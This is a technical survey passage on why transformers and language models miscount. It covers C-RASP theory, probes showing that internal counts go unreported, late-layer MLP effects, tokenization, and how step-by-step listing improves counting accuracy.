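The counting operation counts the positions up to $i$ at which a condition $B$ holds. A program can then compare and combine the counts at each position. For majority, the program counts the 1s and the 0s and checks whether there are more 1s. To test whether a string of brackets is balanced, it checks that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end.

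A masked transformer can run any such program. It represents each count using a head with equal attention weights, and it can compare two counts using only their shares. The same model parameters therefore work at every length, at least in exact arithmetic.

Parity has no C-RASP program because C-RASP cannot test whether a count is odd. It also cannot express retrieval from a growing list, because its attention weights are always equal and so cannot depend on the query. Altabaa and colleagues prove that some retrieval tasks require C-RASP programs of exponential size, while one softmax head of modest width is enough. They found the same gap between trained networks with equal attention weights and ordinary trained networks.

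In 2025, Xinting Huang and colleagues studied an idealized learner that picks the simplest transformer that is correct on all inputs up to some length. They proved that this learner eventually generalizes to all lengths if the task has a program in a version of C-RASP suited to the positional encoding. The theorem does not establish that ordinary training behaves like this learner, or how long the training inputs have to be.

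C-RASP is also of little use for understanding query count as usually posed. Its programs decide conditions with only two outcomes, such as "more a's than b's", whereas a query count has a new possible answer for each additional token. Chang and Bisk's plain task illustrates this difference, because the network may well have the information for the 51st a, but training never connected that information to an answer.

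### Predictions against trained networks

Altabaa and colleagues compared C-RASP and six other theories with trained networks. They trained each network on 8,192 examples with input sizes of 8, 16, 20, 24 and 32, then tested it at sizes up to 256. They combined three network sizes with nine positional schemes, including NoPE with and without a start token, RoPE, ALiBi and sinusoidal positions. A task passed if at least one run scored above 90% at every size, on a scale where the best constant answer scores zero for most tasks.

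One of the other theories relevant to counting assumes the hard attention that Hahn studied and bases its predictions on a class of simple circuits called AC⁰. Another uses a larger class, TC⁰, as an upper limit on what softmax transformers can compute and treats everything within it as easy.

| Task | C-RASP | AC⁰ | TC⁰ | Result up to size 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | easy | hard | easy | passed |
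| Parity of all symbols | hard | hard | easy | failed |
| Parity of two or three fixed positions | easy | easy | easy | passed |
| Balanced brackets, any depth | easy | hard | easy | passed |
| Balanced brackets, at most four deep | easy | easy | easy | failed |

AC⁰ wrongly predicts that the trained networks will fail at majority because it assumes hard attention, while these networks use softmax. TC⁰ wrongly suggests that they will succeed at parity because it ignores training. The networks can learn parity over two or three fixed positions, so telling odd from even is not difficult in itself. They struggle when every symbol can change the answer, as the sensitivity theory described earlier predicts.

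For the bracket tasks, the network has to give all legal next tokens at every position. A closing bracket is legal if more brackets have opened than closed, so with unlimited depth the network only needs to compare the shares of opening and closing brackets. With a depth limit of four, it also has to detect whether exactly four brackets are open. Four brackets are a smaller share of a longer string, so the network needs a fixed reference, as it does for any total. This may be why the networks failed on longer strings in the depth-limited version, even though they learned it at the training lengths. C-RASP predicts success on this version because a program for it exists, but the theory doesn't account for the difference in difficulty between the limited and unlimited versions.

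The pass for unlimited depth is also fragile, since it came from only one of 135 runs, which used a medium-sized network with a start token and NoPE. Balanced brackets belong to the counter languages, whose strings a machine can check by keeping counts. Satwik Bhattamishra, Kabir Ahuja and Navin Goyal studied transformers on such languages in 2020. According to Chang and Bisk, Bhattamishra and his colleagues argued that transformers need positional encodings for parity but cannot use learned ones at greater lengths. The bracket result complements this view because it shows that a network without positional encodings can apply its method to longer strings when the task only requires comparing counts, though training rarely finds that method.

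Across all 16 tasks in the comparison, including graph problems and binary addition, C-RASP predicted 13 results correctly, more than any other theory. AC⁰ and TC⁰ each predicted eight. But networks failed on ten of the tasks, so predicting failure on every task would have been right ten times. C-RASP was wrong on the two bracket tasks with a depth limit and on a simple retrieval task, which networks learned even though C-RASP classifies it as hard.

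### How long the training examples have to be

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) ask how many training examples a network needs and how long they should be. They note that C-RASP theory has predicted well which tasks transformers can generalize to longer sequences, but doesn't provide these numbers. For deeper networks, other researchers have shown that no computable formula can give a sufficient training length from the model's complexity.

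To get numerical results, Henry and colleagues study a weaker transformer that has no positional encoding and rounds every result to one of a fixed set of values. This network cannot compute majority once sequences are long enough, because shares just above and just below one half then round to the same value. But it can check whether every symbol in an alphabet has occurred, that is, whether every count is at least one.

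They prove that if two such networks agree on all strings up to length $C$, they agree on all strings. $C$ depends on the size of the networks, the rounding and the alphabet. With random strings only slightly longer than $C$ and an alphabet of $s$ symbols, the bound on the number of training examples is on the order of $s^C$. With strings $s$ times as long, the bound is lower by a factor of at least $s^C/2$.

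The experiment with 15 symbols shows why length matters so much. A random string of length 15 contains all 15 symbols only about three times in a million, so almost every training example has the answer "no". At length 50, about 60% of strings contain them all. A few thousand strings of length 50 provide far more information about the rule than a million of length 15.

Henry and colleagues trained ordinary networks on this task and two others, then tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. Longer training strings greatly reduced the number of examples needed, as the theory predicts. More complex rules required more examples and longer ones, while network size had little effect. The researchers kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly, so the results do not cover tasks like parity, where training fails from the start. The constants in the bounds are also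 too large to give a usable training length for a real model.

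## Counts that language models hold but do not report

Open language models miscount lists of ten or fifteen items, which are too short for rounding or crowded vectors to be a convincing explanation. Several studies from 2026 point instead to the last step of counting, where the model turns an internal quantity into an output number. They found that a model's activations often contained the correct count even though its answer was wrong.

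### Reading a count from activations

The main tool is the linear probe, a small model that researchers train on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. They run prompts with known counts, record the vector $h$ at one position in one layer, and choose $w$ and $b$ so that

$$\hat{c} = w \cdot h + b$$

comes as close as possible to the count. Then they round $\hat{c}$ on new prompts and check whether it is right. Some probes are classifiers instead, with a separate weight vector for each count. The choice can matter. In models that take images as well as text, *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) found that classifiers could read the count from later layers where a single-number probe was unreliable.

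Researchers often report a probe's accuracy as $R^2$, the share of the variation in the counts that the probe explains. The same $R^2$ means larger errors when the counts cover a wider range. If all counts from 1 to 9 are equally common, an $R^2$ of 0.99 corresponds to a typical error of 0.26, and rounding the probe's output gives the right count about 95% of the time. If the counts run from 1 to 100 instead, the typical error is 2.9, and rounding gives the right count only about 14% of the time.

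The logit lens needs no training. A language model's output head stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of that vector with the final activation vector. The logit lens computes the same scores from earlier layers' activations, which shows the number the model would give if it stopped there. But earlier layers may store a count in a form that the output head can't decode, so the count may be present even when the logit lens gives a wrong number.

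Neither method can prove that the model uses the information it reveals. A probe will pick up any signal that varies with the count. In a list of identical words, for example, the count equals the list's length, so a probe that seems to read the count may only be reading position. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### Two repairs and three tests

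*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) studies Pythia, Mistral and Qwen3 models with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. The main experiments give Qwen3-8B short passages that mention cats among other animals, each followed by a question about the number of cats. The number of cats, the number of other animals, the length of the passage and the spacing of the mentions vary independently, so a probe can't infer the count from length alone.

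At the last position of the prompt, a probe on layer 2 of 36 had an $R^2$ of 0.993 and gave the right count 96% of the time after rounding. The model itself picked the right digit 13.7% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. As a check, Garcia also trained probes on maths word problems with single-digit answers. Those probes had an $R^2$ close to zero, so probes don't find the answer to every kind of question.

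Garcia explains the gap geometrically. An activation vector at right angles to a token's output row cannot raise that token's score. In every layer, the absolute cosine between the count probe's direction and the output rows for number tokens was at most 0.032, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means parallel. Random directions in this space average about 0.012, while a probe for the token the model was about to produce reached 0.115.

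This geometry can't be the whole explanation, because it looks the same when the model counts well. On more natural prompts, such as descriptions of animals in a park, Qwen3-8B was right 88.7% of the time even though the cosine was only 0.015. The model must be able to report counts through directions other than the one the probe found.

Garcia also tried two repairs, both trained on counting prompts with correct answers. The nine-row repair retrains only the output rows for the digits 1 to 9. The attention repair adds small trainable corrections to the query and value matrices in all layers, a method called LoRA. Garcia evaluated them under three protocols:

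- Digits only. The test compares the scores of the nine digits right after the prompt and ignores all other tokens.
- All tokens. The correct digit must have the highest score among about 152,000 tokens.
- Free generation. The model writes a short reply, and the first whole number in it counts as the answer.

| Qwen3-8B | Digits only | All tokens | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% |
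| Nine-row repair | 60.7% | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention repair | 96.0% | 91.7% | 83.1% |

The nine-row repair does equally well in the first two columns because Garcia trained a separate version for the all-token test, where the digits also had to outscore other tokens. In another experiment with 2,000 prompts, rows trained only to choose among digits scored 63.5% when the test compared only digits and 0% when it compared all tokens.

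The repaired model scored 0% in free generation because it never wrote a digit within the first eight tokens. When Garcia allowed only digit tokens during generation, the model was right 59.2% of the time.

A simpler change confirms that other tokens outscore the digits. Multiplying the nine original rows by three doesn't change which digit scores highest, but it raised all-token accuracy from 0% to 26.5%, about the same as the digits-only accuracy in that test. The unchanged model's score in free generation ranged from 0.1% to 38.8% across four setups that differed in prompt format and reply length. These tests therefore partly measure whether the model starts its reply with a number.

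The 83.1% for the attention repair is an average over five training runs on a mix of counting animals, counting letters and addition. Three runs trained only on counting animals scored between 94.5% and 97.0%. Garcia attributes the success to better routing of the count through attention, but this explanation isn't well supported by a comparison of corrections to different parts of the model. With one run per variant, corrections to the MLPs reached 96% in free generation, while corrections to the queries and values reached only 63.5%. The repairs show that a little training is enough to make the model report its counts, but not which component caused the original failure.

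### A late MLP that changes the answer

Venkatesh traced the error to particular MLPs. In the test with ten repeated apples described earlier, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8 and Llama 3.2 3B answered 14. Venkatesh applied the logit lens before and after the attention and MLP blocks in the later layers. In all three models, the final wrong answer appeared after an MLP about 86% to 93% of the way through the network.

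The clearest case is Llama 3.2 3B, where the logit lens shows 10 before the MLP in layer 26 of 28 and 14 after it. Venkatesh replaced this MLP's output with its average output on lists of different words. For 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 15 apples, the model then answered 8, 9, 11, 11, 13 and 14, never off by more than one. This is good evidence that the MLP contributes to the error, although it rests on one prompt per count.

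The evidence from Llama 3.2 1B is weaker. For every list of 8 to 15 apples, the logit lens shows 12 before the MLP in layer 14 and 8 after it. So with ten apples, the MLP replaces one wrong answer with another. Setting the MLP's output to zero didn't help. The model still answered 8 for ten apples, changed its answer from 8 to 16 for twelve and fifteen, and no longer counted eight apples correctly.

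Venkatesh describes the MLP as overwriting the correct count, but probes can still read the count afterwards, with an $R^2$ of 0.93 in the last layer of Llama 3.2 3B. These probes are less convincing than Garcia's because Venkatesh trained them on 13 prompts with 3 to 15 repeated words, and each additional word also made the prompt one token longer.

Putting commas, line breaks or vertical bars between the apples made Llama 3.2 3B answer 10, and the MLP in layer 26 now favoured 10 over 14. Llama 3.2 1B still answered 8. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the main table lists a correct answer with commas, but an appendix reports that no separator helped.

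Separators could help by making the repeated tokens easier to tell apart, as Barbero and colleagues found when they added commas to rows of 1s. But rewording the question also changed Llama 3.2 3B's answer, with two of five wordings leading to the right answer, two to 8 and one to 14. The type of item mattered too, as Llama 3.2 1B correctly counted ten copies of the digit 0 or 1 but answered 8 for ten copies of "cat" or "the". These results suggest that the models have learned to associate certain prompts with certain answers.

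### Different errors on identical prompts

A late MLP would be a useful target for repairs if it caused the same error in many models. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious et al., 2026) tested this by giving seven models the same 1,300 prompts. Each prompt contained a list of 3 to 15 items for the model to count. There were 20 lists for each combination of length and item type. The five item types were common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, and random strings of letters and digits.

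The second column of the table gives accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, in percentage points. The last column, from a larger set of 520 lists of common words, shows how often a probe on the last layer found the right count when the model's answer was wrong.

| Model | Even minus odd | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings | Probe right when model wrong |
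|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | +40 | 70% | 92% | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | +39 | 45% | 70% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +36 | 58% | 77% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 27B | +24 | 38% | 46% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +10 | 86% | 93% | 86% |
| OLMo 2 32B | +5 | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −24 | 43% | 54% | 96% |

With lists of common words, Qwen2.5 32B got every list of ten right but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it usually answered 12. It got 75% of lists of twelve right and none of the lists of fifteen. Attention weights that get closer together as the count rises would make twelve harder than eleven, so they can't explain this pattern. Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers, by contrast, were almost always too low. The small difference between even and odd lengths in OLMo 2 32B could be due to chance.

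The errors depend partly on instruction tuning. Before it, Qwen2.5 32B already did better on even lengths than on odd ones, by 47 points on common words. Instruction tuning increased the difference to 77 points. In the 14B model, the difference rose from 22 to 53 points.

Across the seven models, the probes found the right count for 85% to 96% of the questions the model answered wrongly. When Ait Hou and colleagues shuffled the counts before training the probes, accuracy was about 7%, so the probes had found a real signal. But in the examples of common-word lists, each word is one token, so this signal could again be the length of the list.

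The probes also failed on lists longer than those they were trained on. In Qwen2.5 32B, a probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items returned about 10 for every length from 11 to 15. Another probe, whose training data left out only one length between 11 and 14, still got more than 70% of the lists of that length right. This suggests that the model stores counts along a curve, which a straight line can follow only over the range it was fitted to.

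Ait Hou and colleagues also trained probes to predict the number that the model gave. On the wrong answers, these probes were right only 40% to 76% of the time. A probe that fits a straight line is poorly suited to answers that jump from one even number to the next, whereas the true count rises evenly. The low accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the true count was the stronger signal.

To try to correct the errors, they multiplied the output of one late MLP by −0.5. They used half of the errors at lengths 11, 13 and 15 to choose the layer and the other half to measure the effect. The change corrected 25% of the errors in Qwen2.5 14B and 20% in Qwen2.5 32B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, even though Gemma, like the Qwen models, does better on even lengths. An earlier trial with eight examples had suggested that the change would correct about 69% of Gemma's errors.

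Even in Qwen, the change did more harm than good in the 32B model, where it corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Another method added the average difference between the activations for the right and wrong counts. It corrected 28% to 43% of the errors across the three models, but in Gemma it also made 65% of the previously correct answers wrong. Venkatesh's finding that late MLPs contribute to errors in three small models therefore doesn't mean that models share a mechanism or that the same repair will work in all of them.

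### What tokenization explains

An older explanation for miscounting is tokenization. A model receives "strawberry" as a few tokens, the first of which may be "str", so the letters it has to count are not separate inputs. Zhang, Cao and You (2024) tested this explanation on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*. They generated 1,000 strings of a's and b's for each of several length ranges and varied the format to change how the tokenizer split them. The table shows how often the model counted the a's correctly.

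| Format | 10–20 letters, immediate answer | 10–20 letters, written steps | 30–40 letters, immediate answer | 30–40 letters, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain string | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Commas between letters | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Commas and quotation marks | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

With quotation marks, each letter becomes its own token. This helped most when the model wrote out a running count, because merged tokens make it hard to go through the letters one at a time. When the model answered immediately, accuracy on strings of 30 to 40 letters stayed low in every format, so tokenization wasn't the only obstacle, and probably wasn't the main one at that length. The commas and quotation marks also mark the model's place in the string, so the experiment may overstate the effect of tokenization.

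Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) found in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* that language models have information about the spelling of their tokens, so tokenization does not fully explain why the models miscount letters. They asked Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how often a letter occurs in a word such as "distribution". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models usually answered 1 whatever the word, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

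In most layers, probes at the word's last token found the right count more than 80% of the time. In Qwen2.5 3B, probes for the letters inside single tokens were more than 90% accurate in early layers. The test words and tokens did not occur in the probes' training data, so the probes could not have memorized them. But at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, accuracy was below 80%. Some of the information had not reached that position, which is a different problem from failing to report it.

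Datta and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to late layers that suppress the correct answer. They used the logit lens to track the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the correct one. In the final layer of Qwen2.5 3B, the probability of its usual answer, 1, rose by about 30 percentage points. In Llama 3.2 3B, the corresponding increase was about 7 points.

These measurements are weak evidence of suppression, because the difference between the two probabilities also grows if the wrong answer becomes more likely while the correct one stays the same. The researchers also selected prompts that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to end up more likely than the correct one.

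They found more direct evidence with activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into the processing of another and measures how the output changes. One attention head in the last layer of Qwen2.5 3B made the correct answer less likely. Several heads each carried a small part of the count from the word to the answer, and no head specialized in doing so.

Unlike letters in a word, items in a list are separated by spaces. In the examples that Ait Hou and colleagues give, a list of eleven common words has 11 tokens and a list of eleven random strings has 49. All seven models still counted random strings more accurately than common words, by 7 to 24 points, so splitting items into more tokens is not enough to cause the errors. The comparison doesn't show that extra tokens help, because random strings are also easier to tell apart.

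Another test included one two-word item, such as "new york", in each list, so that a model counting words would give one too many. When the number of items was even, Qwen2.5 32B usually gave the correct count. When there were eleven items, it answered 12 in 85% of cases. Ait Hou and colleagues attribute this to the model's preference for even numbers, but 12 is also the number of words in the list.

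### Whether the model uses the count

The vector that the output head takes as input also contains readable counts. *RepProbe* (2026) tested models that count repeated actions in videos and found that a linear probe on this vector was more accurate than the models' own answers. The output head is also linear, so different output weights would have reported these counts better. But the probe only had to learn to count, while the output head has to predict all kinds of text. When the researchers restricted the answers to the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL settled on "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2 on "eighteen".

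*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* tested more directly whether models use the count by changing the activations of six open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, on a task of counting identical items. In early layers, a probe at the last position of the prompt gave the exact count in 69% to 96% of cases. Moving the probed activation vector along the probe's direction, so that the probe would give a different count, almost never changed the model's answer.

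When the researchers replaced the whole final-layer vector with one from another prompt, the model did produce the first token of that prompt's answer, even when they set the probe's reading back to its original value. The answer therefore depended on parts of the vector that the probe didn't measure. This is strong evidence against the idea that the output head merely fails to read a number stored along the probe's direction.

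The count may still have an effect. Shifting the count signal at every item position halfway through the network changed the answer in three of the six models. And if a model stores counts along a curve, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does for line lengths, moving a vector in a straight line may produce one that corresponds to no count.

Most of these studies use small or older models and short tasks. Ait Hou and colleagues' lists have at most 15 items, and the letter counts in Datta and colleagues' prompts go no higher than 3. Many newer models count such short lists correctly. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* measured counting limits for 205 models, some from 2026. The median limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, counted reliably up to 317.

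Beyond the limits of the six open models, none of the probes gave the exact count. In early layers, their readings still rose with the true count but too slowly, and in the last layer they fell. The researchers fitted these probes to shorter sequences, so the probes may miss part of what the activations contain, as Ait Hou and colleagues' probe did beyond ten items. Still, an unreported internal count better explains errors on short lists than errors beyond these limits, where the internal count may itself be inexact, as Shan and colleagues found in long passages.

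Changing the form of the answer didn't consistently raise the limits either. Across seven model configurations, the limit with answers in English words was between 0.80 and 1.28 times the limit with ordinary numbers. Beyond its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash often gave a number exactly 100 too low. It did this in 32 of its 47 errors with ordinary numbers and 31 of its 62 errors with words, so writing the final answer in digits did not cause the mistake. But the model reasons before it answers, and it may have made the mistake during that reasoning.

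## Writing out the count step by step

A model that miscounts when it answers immediately can often get the same count right by writing a list first. For the a's in "a a b b a c c d a", it might write "a 1, a 2, a 3, a 4". For each entry, the model retrieves the next a and continues the number sequence from the number it just wrote, and transformers do both operations well. The list supplies the previous answer that Chang and Bisk's networks lacked in their plain counting task. The text stores progress between steps, much as the state vector does in a recurrent network, and at the end the model only has to copy the last number.

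Writing out the count creates a new difficulty because the model has to keep its place in the input. The four a's are identical, so the model has to know which of them it has already listed. This is easier when every item has a different name.

### Records scattered through essays

Shan and colleagues used items of that kind, scattering 1 to 20 records, such as "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86", through essays by the investor Paul Graham and asking how many records there were. The passages had 1,000 to 20,000 tokens, with 30 passages for each combination of count and length. In each of twelve model groups, they compared direct answers with answers after thinking, where the model first writes a chain of thought. Ten groups each used a single model with thinking turned on or off, and the other two each used a pair of related models.

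As described earlier, median accuracy for direct answers on the shortest passages fell from 100% at three records to 0% at twenty. Averaged over all counts and lengths, thinking raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group. Six of the twelve groups show the range:

| Model | Direct answer | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.8% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | 35.5% | 98.6% |
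| Qwen3 4B | 31.8% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 29.2% | 79.4% |
| Ministral 3 8B (pair) | 50.1% | 78.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 28.4% | 59.8% |

The list itself seems to account for much of the gain. The researchers switched off thinking in two of the models and told them to write every record as an unnumbered bullet point, then give the total. On passages of about 10,000 tokens with one to ten records, Qwen3 8B produced a complete, correctly ordered list and the right total in 297 of 300 cases, and Gemma 4 E4B did so in 229.

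Training on lists also helped small networks. Shan and colleagues trained two four-layer transformers to count three target characters in shuffled passages of Shakespeare. One learned to list the occurrences before giving the count and reached 95% accuracy on new passages. The other answered directly and reached 21%, compared with 10% for guessing. The lists had no numbers, so the first network couldn't get the count by copying the last number. Each network was trained only once, but the gap is large.

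### Broad and targeted attention

When a model answers directly, the heads that collect the records have to attend to all of them at once, which Shan and colleagues call broad retrieval. To measure how evenly the heads spread their attention, they used a version of the effective length described earlier, applied only to attention on the records. It equals the number of records if they all get the same weight. For the heads that attended most broadly, it averaged about 80% of the true number in both Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B.

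When the model thinks before answering, some attention heads focus on the next record in the passage just before the model writes each item. In one example with ten records, 92%, 89% and 90% of the attention that a Qwen head gave to records went to the next one at three successive steps. The model is repeating the needle-in-a-haystack task once per record, so it doesn't have to give all ten records equal weight in a single step.

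Switching heads off confirms that both broad and targeted heads matter. When the models answered directly, removing the 32 broadest heads in Qwen changed its count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, compared with 4.0% for random heads from the same layers. Removing the six broadest in Gemma changed its count by 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for random heads. When the models used thinking, removing the most targeted heads made Qwen fail to list the next record 60 percentage points more often, and Gemma 80 points more often. Removing random heads raised these failures by 10 points or less. The effect on the final count is less specific to the targeted heads, because removing random heads throughout the rest of the answer also made the count wrong 37 points more often in Qwen and 57 points more often in Gemma.

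### How clearly the running count is stored

Shan and colleagues also tested how well a model's activations separate one running count from the next. When the model answered directly, they took the activation vector at the end of each record in the passage. When it used thinking, they took the vector at the end of each item it had listed. A classifier then assigned each vector to the count whose average vector was nearest. For Qwen, on inputs with ten records, the classifier was right 46% of the time for direct answers and 98% with thinking.

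The 98% overstates the benefit. The researchers chose inputs for which the model's list was correct, complete and numbered, so the classifier could have simply detected the number the model had just written. Across all the lists they could parse, with one to ten records, accuracy was 59% for Qwen and 72% for Gemma, compared with 46% and 40% for direct answers. Thinking still gives a clearer running count, but the improvement is much smaller than the increase from 46% to 98%.

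These low figures seem to conflict with the accurate probes in the previous section. In the direct-answer test with one to ten records, a linear probe on the same layers had an $R^2$ of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.83 for Gemma. But the running counts in this test have a standard deviation of only 2.45, so the probes' typical errors are

$$2.45\sqrt{1-0.91} \approx 0.73 \quad\text{and}\quad 2.45\sqrt{1-0.83} \approx 1.0 .$$

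If the errors follow a normal distribution, rounding the probe's estimate gives the right count about 50% of the time for Qwen and 38% for Gemma, close to the classifier's 46% and 40%. A probe's estimates can track the count well from 1 to 10 and still be too imprecise to distinguish 6 from 7. Garcia's probe, used on short passages, was more accurate, which made such errors much less likely.

*Counting on Thinking* (2026) uses the term "construction hypothesis" for the idea that thinking forms a count that direct answers lack. Shan and colleagues' measurements fit a weaker version, in which direct answers also have a running count, but an imprecise one.

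### Copying progress from one step to another

To test whether the models use this running count, Shan and colleagues copied activations between steps in unnumbered lists of ten records. For example, they replaced the activations for the fifth listed item with those for the sixth. If a model uses these activations to track its place in the list, it should then skip the sixth record and list the seventh. Qwen did this in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21. When the item kept its own activations, Qwen never skipped a record and Gemma skipped one in two of the 30 trials. After a successful skip, the models almost always listed the next record correctly too.

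The experiment shows that the copied activations hold the model's place in the passage, but not that they hold a count, although the researchers describe them as an internal counter that guides the list. The activations also contain the name of the city, so a model that has just listed Seoul only needs to find the record after it. It can do this without tracking whether Seoul was the fifth record or the sixth.

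Once the models have written their list, they rely on it for the final answer. Erasing the activations of the original records at that point left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma, while erasing those of the list lowered it to 1% and 15%. This may also explain why the kind of item matters less with thinking. Replacing the cities with flowers lowered the accuracy of a classifier for the final count by 2 points in Qwen and not at all in Gemma, far less than the drops described earlier for direct answers.

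### How small errors multiply

A list is only as reliable as its steps. If the model misses each record with probability $\gamma$, independently of the others, it lists all $N$ records with probability

$$(1-\gamma)^N .$$

With 20 records, a miss rate of 1% gives 82% accuracy and a rate of 5% gives 36%. Longer lists need much lower rates:

| Miss rate per step | 20 items | 100 items | 500 items |
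|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 61% |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0% |

Shan and colleagues fitted this formula to the median accuracy with thinking, adding a small failure rate that doesn't depend on the count. It predicted accuracy at counts left out of the fit with a typical error of 3.6 percentage points. This good fit doesn't prove that the steps fail independently. The formula also assumes that errors never cancel, although a model that misses one record and lists another twice still gets the right total.

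The miss rate rises with passage length. With thinking, Gemma 4 E4B counted five records correctly in all 30 passages of 1,000 tokens but in only 13 of 30 passages of 20,000 tokens. If misses caused all the errors, the model missed about 15% of the records in the longer passages. Its accuracy on those passages was only 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly.

In most groups, the fitted miss rate grew roughly in proportion to length, but this trend can't be safely extended to longer passages. Fits to passages of up to 20,000 tokens were typically off by 44 points for Qwen3 32B and 18 points for Gemma 4 31B when predicting accuracy at 25,000 to 100,000 tokens. Qwen's larger error may be partly because it ran without YaRN, a method that adapts RoPE to inputs beyond the model's original context of 32,768 tokens.

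Thinking can reduce accuracy when the output has a length limit. With a single record in 100,000 tokens, Qwen3 32B was right in 22 of 30 cases when it answered directly and in 14 of 30 with thinking. In 12 of the 16 failures with thinking, it reached the 4,096-token limit, usually while repeating itself.

### Adding up partial counts

A model may count more accurately if each step covers several items, because fewer steps mean fewer chances for error. Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy* (2026), using lists of one repeated word, such as "apple". They split each list into parts with vertical bars and asked the model to write the count for each part and then the sum. The parts had 6 to 9 items for the open models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

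| Model and list length | Whole list, direct | Whole list, steps | Split list, direct | Split list, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 31–40 items | 6% | 3% | 5% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B, 31–40 items | 2% | 0% | 3% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 31–40 items | 40% | 30% | 0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o, 91–100 items | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 items | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

Combining list splitting with written steps worked best for every model, and for most of them neither helped much alone. Gemini is an exception, probably because it reasons before answering even without being told to write steps. The table also understates how useful written steps are. The whole-list prompt included only an instruction to count step by step, not to write a number after each item. Identical apples also make it hard for a model to keep its place, unlike the cities used by Shan and colleagues.

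The error formula applies to parts instead of single items. A list of nearly 100 items has about five parts, so GPT-4o's 86% accuracy corresponds to about 97% per part. To reach 86% by listing 100 items individually, it would have to miss fewer than one in 600. Most remaining errors were in the counts for individual parts. The models correctly added the counts they had written in 86% to 100% of cases.

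Inside Qwen2.5 7B, the running count restarted after each bar between parts, and the last item and comma in a part held that part's count. A few attention heads carried that count to the step where the model wrote it out. Hasani and colleagues then took two answers, one with partial counts of 7, 4 and 8 (total 19) and one with 5, 6 and 3 (total 14), and swapped their internal activations for the second part. The totals changed to 21 and 12, as expected if the model adds up what is stored at the written steps.

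The restart may also explain why splitting a list can make a model's direct answers less accurate. In lists of 11 to 30 items, 44% of Llama's wrong answers and 13% of Qwen's equaled the size of the largest part. These models sometimes reported one partial count instead of the sum.

Hasani and colleagues attribute the limit on large counts to the number of layers. That explanation is too broad, because the one-layer constructions described earlier can count up to any fixed maximum. Their results are better evidence of how trained models count than of what the architecture allows. The method also requires someone to insert the bars, and a program that can split the list could usually count it too.

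### When the written steps are wrong

Written steps don't help a model that can't carry them out. Yehudai and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B to reason step by step about how often a number occurred in a list. Its errors still grew with the length of the list, and it failed in two ways.

In one case, the model wrote a Python program and, with no way to run code, made up the result. For a list with eleven 1s, the invented output was 10. In the other case, it went through the list item by item but lost its place. It added a 2 that wasn't in the list and counted seven instead of six.

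Yehudai and colleagues take this as support for their view that transformers need external tools to count reliably. A result from one model with two billion parameters is weak evidence for such a general claim, especially since Qwen3 4B averaged 94% with thinking in Shan and colleagues' test. The lists contained few different numbers, each repeated many times, which made it particularly easy to lose track of the position in the list.

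### More items or more text

Longer inputs usually contain more items, so tests of long inputs rarely show whether length or the number of items causes the errors. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) varied the two separately in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*. They gave sixteen models between 2 and 2,000 short items and asked for an exact total, such as the number of positive reviews or the sum of the answers to arithmetic problems. They used only items that all the models had answered correctly when given one at a time.

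Success rates fell slowly at first as the number of items grew, then steeply. At 1,000 items, no model succeeded more than 40% of the time, and at 2,000 all were below 20%. The researchers then added irrelevant sentences to every item, which raised the average length from 136 to 326 tokens but hardly changed success rates for the same number of items. Across all inputs, success correlated at −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with the length of the text. When the number of items was fixed, the correlation with length was close to zero.

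This seems to contradict Shan and colleagues, who found that longer passages lower accuracy even when the number of records stays the same. The tasks differ in how hard it is to find the next item. In Chen and colleagues' lists, every entry counts and the next one follows directly, so filler adds no steps and doesn't make entries harder to find. In the essays, longer passages put more text between the records, which makes each one easier to miss.

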